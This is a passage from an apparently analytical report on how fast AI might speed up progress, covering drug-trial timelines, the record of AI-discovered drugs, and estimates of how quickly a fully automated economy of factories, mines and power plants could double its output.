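The research figures also provide a rough check on Tadepalli's forecast. In that model, each doubling of METR's task length lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people, so the share needing people should have fallen by about two-thirds between March and August. At Anthropic, the share of research that people led fell by only a quarter, from 99 to 74 per cent. Putting this slower decline into Tadepalli's formula reduces the return on capability from 3.45 to about one, no higher than the return on efficiency. However, five months of data from one company is weak evidence, and companies may take time to hand over tasks that AI can already do.

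## Medicine: trials on living subjects

To find out whether a drug works, a company has to give it to people and wait. Computing can't shorten the time a tumour takes to shrink or a scarred lung takes to get worse. But much of the time spent on trials goes to other things, such as finding patients.

### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, typically a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials then give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase II trials test for signs that it works in a few hundred patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

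*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate averages for each stage. The last column of the table is calculated from its success rates.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost (millions of 2018 dollars) | Share that moves on | Candidates needed for one approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
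| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | 12 | 68% | 11.8 |
| Phase I | 17 | 7 | 60% | 8.0 |
| Phase II | 27 | 21 | 36% | 4.8 |
| Phase III | 26 | 89 | 66% | 1.7 |
| FDA review | 16 | 3 | 88% | 1.1 |

The stages take nearly ten years in total, and only 8.5 per cent of candidates get through all of them. The rate is 4.1 per cent for cancer drugs and 17.8 per cent for drugs for blood diseases. A successful drug costs about $173 million to develop, including studies after approval. Adding the cost of failures raises this to $516 million, and adding that of tying up money for years raises it to $879 million.

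The time from the start of Phase I to approval averages about seven years in the table. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports a longer median of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. The two sources use different data, so part of the gap may be due to method. Either way, AI has not yet sped up the industry as a whole.

### Where ten years of trials go

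The 2025 figures come from IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and collects data on them, and they show roughly how the ten years divide up. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months for a typical trial. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) reports that the gaps between trials added about 17 months to a whole programme in 2024, and *Global R&D Trends 2026* (IQVIA Institute, 2026) reports that they then grew by three months.

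| Activity | Months | How estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 49 | Three trials in a row, 16.3 months each |
| Treating and following patients, analysing results | 35 | The remainder |
| Gaps between trials | 20 | 17 months plus 3 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | Sertkaya and colleagues |
| Total | 120 | Median for 2025 |

Medians cannot strictly be added like this, and Phase III trials probably recruit more slowly than Phase I trials. But the estimate suggests that waiting for the drug to act takes less than a third of the time. The table has no separate row for thinking, which takes up part of the analysis, part of the review, and part of the gaps between trials, when companies decide whether to continue and plan the next trial. AI could shorten the analysis, the review and the gaps.

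Recruitment is harder to speed up. Generate Biomedicines gave the first patient its AI-optimised asthma antibody in January 2026. The company expects to finish recruiting for its two Phase III trials, of 786 people each, in the first half of 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in Primack and Rychlewski's *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026), fears that AI will help with statistics and regulatory paperwork but not with opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients.

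### Faster discovery, then faster trials

Suppose finding a target and a molecule takes two years. Adding the 31 months of laboratory and animal tests and ten years of trials and review brings the total to 175 months, or about 14 and a half years. The table shows how that total changes if AI cuts the first step to three weeks, and then if companies also redesign the trials.

| Step | Now | Faster discovery | Discovery and combined trial | Everything faster |
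|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and molecule | 24 months | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 months | 31 months | 31 months | 15 months |
| Phase I | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Phases II and III | 80 months | 80 months | 37 months | 37 months |
| Review | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| Total | 175 months | 152 months | 109 months | 71 months |
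| Speed-up | 1 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |

Discovery becomes about 35 times as fast in the second column, but the whole project speeds up by only 15 per cent. This is another example of Amdahl's law. Even if all the work before Phase I took no time, the project would be less than 1.5 times as fast.

*Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* is the source of the figures for Phases II and III. It assumes that a combined Phase II and III trial takes 37 months, compared with 6.7 years for the two in sequence. The combined trial is modelled on the HEALEY trial, which tests several drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, within one organisation. Each drug needs about 160 patients, and the randomised comparison follows each patient for six months. ALS usually progresses quickly enough for six months to be informative, so a combined trial in a slower disease would probably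 save less time. The last column simply assumes that the other steps could also take about half as long or less.

If discovery alone got faster, a drug project started on the first day of the boom would reach patients after almost 13 years, too late to count toward the forecast of a century's progress in a decade. With a combined trial, it would take nine years. In the most optimistic column, it would take six, leaving researchers time within the decade to learn from one generation of drugs and begin designing the next, but not to finish it.

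AI could also increase the number of drugs in development at once, but the trials would need more volunteers. The average trial sizes in Sertkaya and colleagues imply about 6,300 volunteers per approved drug, including those who test the drugs that fail. This assumes that a failed drug goes through as many trials in each phase it enters as a successful one. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, which implies roughly half a million volunteers. Ten times as many launches a year would need five million volunteers annually, or about two million if AI eliminated all failures.

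Cheaper early research would save more money than time. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that laboratory and animal work accounts for 40 per cent of the total cost of developing a medicine, including failures and the cost of capital. Companies pay for this work on about 12 candidates for each one approved, years before they earn anything. By contrast, Michael Santoro (2026) argues in an opinion piece for ProMarket that the search for molecules was never the costly part of making a medicine, or the part most prone to failure.

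### Eroom's law

In the past, drug research became less productive even as its tools improved. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall. In 2012, Jack Scannell, then a financial analyst, and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. Many of the inputs to research became much cheaper over the same period. Scannell notes in an essay for the OECD that the cost of DNA sequencing, for example, fell even faster than computer chips improved.

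Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes, which he discussed again with Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* in 2026. First, every new drug has to compete with all the old ones, many of them good and very cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem. Second, regulators have become more cautious since the thalidomide disaster led to stricter American law in 1962, and they rarely loosen a rule once they have tightened it. Third, companies got used to responding to problems by adding staff and spending more money. Fourth, the industry overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening of compounds would improve a drug's odds of working in people.

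Many people would also blame fishing out, the idea that the easier drugs have already been found. *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a 2016 paper, objects that this explanation can be circular, because people often infer from the fall in productivity that the remaining drugs are hard to find, then use that to explain the fall. It also argues that the old discoveries may have been harder to make than they look now.

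The paper instead emphasises predictive validity, which is how closely results in a laboratory model match results in patients. Suppose a company screens 100 compounds and picks the one with the best score, and that scores have a correlation of 0.2 with how well the compounds work in people. On average, the chosen compound will be 0.50 standard deviations better than a typical one. Screening 10,000 compounds raises this to 0.77, while keeping to 100 compounds and improving the correlation to 0.3 raises it to 0.75. A small improvement in a poor model therefore helps about as much as a hundredfold increase in screening, though the advantage of improving the model shrinks if it is already good.

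The record of failures fits this account. According to *Six decades of evidence*, 80 to 91 per cent of drugs that entered trials have failed since the 1960s, and biological causes accounted for about 77 per cent of the failures with a reported reason. The paper is a reply to a critic who does not think animal models are the root cause, so the diagnosis is still disputed.

Since about 2010, drugs per billion dollars have been roughly flat. Scannell considers that an improvement but sees no clear rise. He calls the wilder forecasts for AI in drug research "preposterous" and says that with data from poor models of disease, AI "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". But he thinks the tools are very useful where researchers combine them with realistic models.

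### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I, well above the industry's historical average, but only about 40 per cent succeeded in Phase II, which is close to the average.

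*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes the same pattern in newer data. Among small companies, 75 per cent of AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than for comparable programmes without AI, but the two groups did about equally well in Phase II. The sample was small, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to analyse.

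This is probably because most of these companies used AI to design a molecule for a target that was already known. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic or to break down too quickly, which helps in Phase I. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a perfect molecule will fail if it acts on the wrong target. At the success rates in the first table, raising Phase I success from 60 to 75 per cent would increase a drug's chance of approval from 12.5 to 15.6 per cent. Doubling Phase II success instead would increase it to 25 per cent. Primack and Rychlewski report that a 2026 review in the journal *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" for much the same reason.

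The strongest case for AI so far is probably rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. In a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. A Phase III trial of about 320 patients began in September 2026. Each patient takes the drug for only one year, but results are not due until October 2029.

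Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. In two Phase III trials, about 70 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. It also beat an approved rival in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). But it is doubtful whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and aimed at a known target, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even this success will have taken about seven years from molecule to decision.

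There have also been clear failures. An ALS drug that Verge Genomics identified using AI never got past Phase I. Recursion dropped several programmes after a setback in a rare tumour disorder and disappointing results with its lead drug, a treatment candidate for malformed blood vessels in the brain. But PharmaVoice reports that another Recursion drug, REC-4881, reduced the number of precancerous growths in the bowel by a median of 43 per cent over three months. Recursion licensed that molecule from Takeda after AI suggested the disease to try it on. Reusing a molecule this way avoids much of the early work, but the drug still needs trials in its new disease.

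### When search outruns the laboratory

A result announced in September 2026 shows how quickly AI can now produce things for biologists to test. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. That is roughly 20,000 hours of agent time, about as many hours as one person works in ten years. In early October, nobody yet knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Finding out what such a system does usually takes experiments with living cells.

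Credit for the finding is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, told CNN that a team there had already made essentially the same finding and shared the unpublished work with Claude. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

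In November, OpenAI described protein designs by its GPT-6.2 model in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026). Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News. That success rate is quite good if tests are cheap. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of attaching to its target, testing 26 designs gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does.

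But a drug that binds to its target also has to reach the right tissue, last long enough and do no serious harm elsewhere in the body. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), the review that Primack and Rychlewski discuss, likewise states that finding a molecule that binds involves only some of the properties that drug developers have to get right. For both the enzyme and the proteins, AI has moved the bottleneck from the search to laboratory work, and for any that become medicines it will move on to clinical trials.

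### The COVID-19 vaccines

The best evidence that trials can go much faster comes from 2020. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use 11 months later, in December. That time included human trials, and the work was done without anything like today's AI.

Several things made this possible. Researchers had spent years on mRNA vaccines and on related coronaviruses, so they already knew which viral protein to use and how to keep it in the right shape. Governments paid for trials and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. That money let companies start later phases before finishing earlier ones and manufacture doses they might have to throw away. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for the trials within months.

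The high infection rate mattered just as much. A vaccine trial can end once enough volunteers have caught the disease, so roughly

waiting time = cases needed/(number of volunteers × monthly risk of infection)

Pfizer's main Covid-19 vaccine trial recruited more than 43,000 people and reached its final count of 170 cases in under four months. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many volunteers to finish as quickly. A vaccine against a rare disease would take many years to test this way.

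Even in this emergency, procedure caused some delay. The FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its results, according to a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

Trials for slow diseases are hard to shorten. In a disease such as Alzheimer's, patients may decline over years, so the gap between treated and untreated patients opens gradually. Enrolling more patients can shorten a trial a little. But if the gap grows steadily, halving the trial's length halves the difference between the groups, and detecting it equally well takes four times as many patients. Recruitment is already the longest part of many trials, so finding the extra patients could easily make the trial slower overall. If a drug takes three years to have any effect,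 a one-year trial will miss the effect however many people take part.

Establishing that a drug is safe also takes time and many participants. If 20,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700 (three divided by the number of people, a standard rule for 95 per cent confidence). Doctors recognised rare heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines only once millions of people had received them.

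### Ways to shorten the wait

Trials can be shorter if they use a surrogate measure, an early sign that stands in for the result patients care about. Cancer researchers often measure how long a drug keeps a tumour from growing, since survival takes longer to observe. The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on such measures, and drugs that receive it finish clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Biological markers can also help companies make better choices. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that Pfizer's success rate in Phase II rose from 19 to 53 per cent with assessments based on such markers, although other changes at Pfizer may have contributed.

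A treatment can improve a surrogate without helping the patient. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, around 1990, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Some newer results are uncertain for the same reason. In November 2026, a large trial found that ivonescimab with chemotherapy delayed the progression of lung cancer for longer than Keytruda with chemotherapy, but it was still unclear whether patients lived longer (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*). Searching old trials for better surrogates may be one of AI's most valuable uses in medicine. It would work best where earlier researchers had followed patients long enough to record the real outcome, but those records do not exist for new kinds of treatment, such as drugs meant to slow ageing.

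Simulated patients are a more ambitious idea. A digital twin is a model that predicts how a particular patient would do, including without treatment. If twins replaced half the placebo group in a trial with 160 patients in each group, the company would have to recruit 240 people instead of 320, but the trial would still take as long for each of them. Replacing the treated patients as well would require a model that predicts what a new drug does in a human body, and researchers can check such a model only against people who have taken similar drugs. Simulations could do more good before trials begin, by weeding out drugs that would fail. Failures account for about three-quarters of the cost of developing a drug, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of attempts to combine such models with miniature organs grown on chips.

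Regulatory reform would save little time if it only made reviews faster. Abolishing the 16-month review would make the 175-month project only 10 per cent faster. Rules about how large trials must be, how long they must last and whether phases can overlap affect much more of the total. The relatively simple changes that Amodei hopes for would have to target these rules, and they could save some of the months now spent on gaps and recruitment. But Scannell thinks regulators' caution mostly reflects what the public wants, and doubts that many people would go back to the way researchers treated patients in 1950.

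Regulators could also approve more drugs on early evidence and require companies to keep following the people who take them. Post-approval studies already last about three years on average. Patients would get good drugs sooner, but more of them would also take bad ones, and doctors would still need years to tell them apart.

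## Factories, mines and energy: how fast physical capital can grow

Companies have to manufacture new drugs, chips and batteries before anyone can use them, and much of the research behind these products also requires manufactured equipment. If research became ten times as fast, the world would soon need many more factories, mines and power plants.

Today, a shortage of workers would keep the number of factories from growing quickly. A carmaker that doubled its number of factories could not easily find twice as many people to run them. But if AI-controlled robots could do all the work, factories could make the robots, as well as the machines and building materials for more factories. The rapid, self-sustaining growth that might follow is called an industrial explosion.

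### How fast machines can copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it can produce everything it needs. Its stock of machines and buildings can expand at this maximum rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, if it reinvests all its output.

Suppose an economy has 150 identical machines and makes only steel and more machines. A machine in a steel mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory builds one new machine a year from 10 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The economy's growth depends on how it divides its machines between steel mills and machine factories.

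| In machine factories | In steel mills | Steel made | Machines built | Worn out | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 600 tonnes | 60 | 15 | 30% |
| 100 | 50 | 1,000 tonnes | 100 | 15 | 57% |
| 75 | 75 | 1,500 tonnes | 75 | 15 | 40% |

In the first row, half the machine factories stand idle for lack of steel, and in the last row, half the steel goes unused. In the middle row, all the factories run and use all the steel, so its growth rate of 0.57 a year is this economy's Von Neumann rate. If the economy keeps dividing new machines in the same proportions, it doubles in size every ln 2/0.57 ≈ 1.2 years.

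With many sectors, the calculation uses the equation

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of every sector's output. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services that a sector uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. The Von Neumann rate is the value of g at which some mix of sectors can all grow in step.

### A doubling every year

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly once a year. Binder, who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives the details in a series of LessWrong posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The series combines 2017 US government tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, with data on each industry's equipment and buildings. It assumes that robots and AI do all the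 work but that no other technology improves.

The next table gives the doubling times from a May 2026 revision, which moderately lowered the growth rates. Each row keeps the factors from the rows above and adds another that slows growth.

| Brake | Today's use of factories | Running day and night, with maintenance | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
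| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery times | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. The result is not specific to the United States. A coarser calculation with free labour gives doubling times from 12 months in France to 21 months in Germany. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are distorted.

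Simple arithmetic also gives a figure of about this size. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value had been new capital and nothing had worn out, the capital stock would have been growing at about 48% a year, compounded continuously, which would double it in about a year and a half. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites several other estimates that agree with its own, including Davidson and Hadshar's from 2025. They all assume full automation, so their agreement isn't evidence that it will happen.

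### Robots and computing power

Robots add little to the doubling time because they would pay for themselves quickly. A robot working every hour of the year at a job worth $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work, so a body that cost $30,000 would pay for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots made in small numbers currently cost low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they contain much the same parts as cars. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for around $13,500.

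The robots also need computing power for their AI. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes a quadrillion calculations a second, the central estimate from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith. A server with eight AI chips, running around the clock, could then replace about 130 workers. Including its share of the data centre, the server would cost about $425,000, or roughly $3,300 per worker replaced.

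If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with factories running day and night rises from 11 months to 18. This cuts the growth rate by about 40 per cent, although Binder writes in the summary that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. A tenfold increase is also a mild test for computing, since Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000.

### Ore, oil and electricity

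Miners usually dig the best ore first, so each further tonne of metal takes more machinery. In the two-sector example, if steel took twice as many machines to produce, growth would fall from 57 to 40 per cent. Copper is the most worrying of the widely used metals. The copper content of the average ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would mean mining about as much copper again.

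According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as today if the economy doubled, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. After tenfold growth, the ore would contain only about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is held within the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

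Even so, costlier metal mining lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Mining is a small part of the supply chain for new capital, and iron, the metal a growing economy needs most, is abundant. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

Oil is a much harder limit. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Building a second economy the size of the present one would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. An economy five times today's size would need at least 2,500 billion, so it could not run on oil as today's does. There is enough coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

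The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity. Power plants that burn no fuel need more upfront capital, which slows growth. The figures below assume that factories run day and night, and they leave out construction times and consumption.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas needing five times as much capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
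| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

The headline estimate of about a year includes only part of this slowdown. A solar economy would take more than three years to double if construction times and consumption slowed it in the same proportion as a fossil-fuelled one. It would also need more storage or a second source of power, because four hours of batteries would not keep factories running through a winter night.

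### Construction and consumption

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could have been producing something. Today, investors lose a few per cent a year while they wait for a project to be finished. In an economy that doubles every ten months, capital committed to a two-year project misses out on more than two doublings.

Tesla built its Shanghai gigafactory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. On average, capital sits idle for about half the construction time, because builders install some of it near the end. Binder assumes that buildings sit idle for six months on average and equipment for one month, which corresponds to factories that take about a year to build. If buildings instead sat idle for two years and equipment for six months, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, but the economy would still double every 18 months.

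Of the factors in the table, consumption slows growth the most. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder represents an automated economy with a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. Because returns are so high, the planner reinvests about half of net output.

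Real owners may or may not do the same. Competition could push them to reinvest more. Suppose two countries start equal and can grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. A country that fears its neighbour might therefore feel unable to reinvest less. But people who expected a war, or expected their property to be confiscated, might prefer to consume while they could.

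Growth could also slow if people had as much as they wanted. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. After that, continued growth would depend on new wants, or on projects with no natural end, such as an arms race.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

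These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, like the middle row of the two-sector table. The American economy is closer to one with a poor mix, and its shops and office blocks are of little use for making machine tools. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of its output, compared with 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix, and construction makes up 4.7 per cent, compared with nearly 20 per cent.

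Binder modelled the change from one mix to the other with a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables. Electricity generation would double about four years after AI became able to do all the work, and again about two years later. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Prices of physical goods would probably rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

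Machinery and metal output could double within months, because current production is small compared with what the economy would need. Electricity output would grow more slowly, since the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output would hardly help, as the factories that make capital goods could not use the extra money any faster. Dismantling existing buildings would hardly help either, because most are in use and houses contain few parts that a steel mill could use.

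The forecast of a century's progress in a decade depends more on the delay before robots can do all physical work than on the eventual growth rate. If AI could do all physical work at the start of the decade, energy supply might quadruple in six years. If robots took five years to become good enough, energy supply would have doubled only once by the ninth year, and laboratories would have to do most of the decade's research with roughly the equipment and energy that ordinary growth provided.

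### Factories designed for robots

The estimate of about a year assumes the production methods of 2017, which companies designed around human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes the offices, canteens and payroll departments that robots do not need, which raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year, even with construction delays. Capital could also be cheaper and less durable. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so most of the useful life of a 30-year machine is worth almost nothing to its owner.

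Older production methods can also speed growth. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, which has more than halved the Von Neumann rate since 1947. A 1947 steel mill employs more people than a modern one but ties up less capital, which is an advantage if robot labour is nearly free. Binder combines such changes to reach a central estimate of one to two a year for the Von Neumann rate, or a doubling every four to eight months.

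This estimate is less certain than the one-year figure. The AI system Claude supplied the limits on how flimsy each kind of equipment could be, without basing them on measurements. The calculation also leaves out all time spent on permits and the earlier adjustment for scarcer ore and oil.

Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. In a simplified version of the model with one kind of capital,

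growth rate = r × e^(−growth rate × delay)

where r is the rate without delays. With a delay of six months, an r of 1 gives a growth rate of 0.70. Machines ten times as productive would raise r to 10 but the growth rate only to 2.65. Better machines alone therefore run into diminishing returns unless factories also go up faster.

The economy also cannot grow faster than its power plants can produce the energy needed to build their own replacements. With today's solar technology this takes about 1.6 years, which caps growth at 0.64 a year even if everything else is instantaneous. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sketches a much lighter solar power system, built to last one year instead of 25. A version with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, together with the factories that make it, could double every 16 days.

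That design needs abundant robots and a type of solar cell that no company yet makes on a large scale. It also assumes almost no delay between production steps, although even a 12-day delay at every link would keep the doubling time within about a month. At around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power use, it would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, though seawater contains more iodine.

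Living things grow faster still. Some algae and bacteria double every couple of hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that physics permits very fast reproduction, but they are a poor guide to industry. A self-reproducing industry has to make everything from ball bearings to computer chips, starting from rock and sunlight, while a rat only has to produce more rats from ready-made food. Binder also points out that algae cannot generate electricity or hold up a large structure.

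### Whether chips would be the limit

The supply of advanced chips may be a tighter constraint than energy. Some doubt that the world could double its production of advanced chips every year, as the rest of the economy would require. They think money cannot quickly expand such a complex industry, though the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Others reply that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, data centres account for only 0.5 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix, so the economy could afford to build far more chip factories than it initially needs, to make up for their long construction times.

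At Binder's central estimate, about 10 million AI chips could do the work of 160 million people, roughly the number employed in the United States. If that is right, the supply of chips would not delay the first doubling. But if doing each worker's job took 100 times as much computing power, which is still within Carlsmith's range, the same work would require a billion chips.

The tables are not well suited to settling this. They distinguish 398 sectors by what they buy, but record capital for only about 70 broader industries. Each detailed sector is therefore assigned the average capital needs of its group, so a chip factory appears to need no more capital than the other sectors in its group. The tables also cannot show that, as *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out, a single company makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, or that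 engineers have to run real silicon wafers through a factory to find out why chips fail. Binder accepts that chips, robots and vehicles could be tighter limits than energy and are harder to analyse.

### Waiting for turbines

The AI boom is already testing how quickly industry responds to a sudden rise in demand. Many data centre owners want gas turbines to supply their electricity. Annual demand for gas-fired power has passed 100 gigawatts, three times its level before the pandemic, and the wait for a turbine has reached five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). The manufacturer GE Vernova has orders for 116 gigawatts and is now selling turbines for delivery in 2031, as Jaffe (2026) reports in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*.

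AlgeriaTech puts GE Vernova's current output at about 20 gigawatts a year, so the backlog is nearly six years' work. The company aims to make 24 gigawatts a year by 2028 and about 30 by 2030. That is growth of roughly 10 per cent a year, and at that rate output doubles in seven years rather than one. The whole industry can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, while customers are ordering about 110. New casting, forging and machining lines take years to set up.

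Other power equipment is scarce too. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* lists typical waits of one to three years for large transformers. Buyers who cannot get a turbine can sometimes use piston engines, which have the same wait but are easier to install in small units. The engines may produce more emissions per unit of electricity.

Binder leaves such waits out of the model because they are mostly time spent in a queue. A power transformer takes about three months to make once its turn comes. Omitting the queues is reasonable when estimating the fastest growth that is physically possible, since more factories would shorten them and robots could help to build and run those factories. But the queues exist because capacity has not kept up with demand, even though customers have a great deal of money. Manufacturers may fear that demand will collapse once they have expanded, and cheap robots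 would not remove that risk.

Turbines also show how average manufacturing capacity can hide a bottleneck. A country might have plenty of machinery factories and still be unable to build power plants because a few specialised foundries are full. Engineers would look for a substitute, as some now do with piston engines, but each substitution takes time and may create a new queue elsewhere.

Waiting for a permit or grid connection ties up less capital than a half-built factory does, because the company has usually not yet bought much steel or machinery. Companies could also apply years in advance. But if the economy doubled every year and approval took three years, they would have to apply now for eight times as many sites as they are currently building on. Planning offices and grid operators would have to process those applications, so their work would need to speed up as much as construction.

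Deep-sea mining is an example of how regulation can stop production altogether. Nodules on the floor of the Pacific contain more nickel and cobalt than all known reserves on land, and machines could vacuum them up without drilling or blasting. As of 2025, nobody had mined them commercially. *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes this to the lack of final rules from the International Seabed Authority, not to any technical obstacle.

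Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it, since places that allowed robot factories would soon become much richer than places that banned them. That argument is stronger for factories, which companies can build almost anywhere, than for copper mines and power lines, which have to go where the ore and the customers are.

### The last few tasks

Tables of past purchases cannot show whether AI and robots will ever be able to do all the work. The forum writer Vasco Grilo, in a note on Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, accepts that the calculations prove an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they are very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder concedes much of this. In the first part of the series, Binder treats economists' forecasts of slow growth as, in effect, predictions that full automation will not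 happen, and accepts that they may be right.

Nearly complete automation might be enough to keep production growing for a while. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This works if most workers can learn the remaining task, such as fitting cables in awkward spaces. If it takes ten years of training, as maintaining a lithography machine might, former shop assistants and accountants would not help much, and production could stall long before that point.

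How much owners reinvest matters almost as much. With factories running day and night, and every constraint except consumption included, growth is 59 per cent a year. If owners reinvested only a fifth of what remained after replacing worn-out capital, growth would fall to about 12 per cent a year and output would take six years to double. That would still be about four times as fast as the world economy grows now, but output would only slightly more than triple in a decade.

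## From faster sectors to a faster economy

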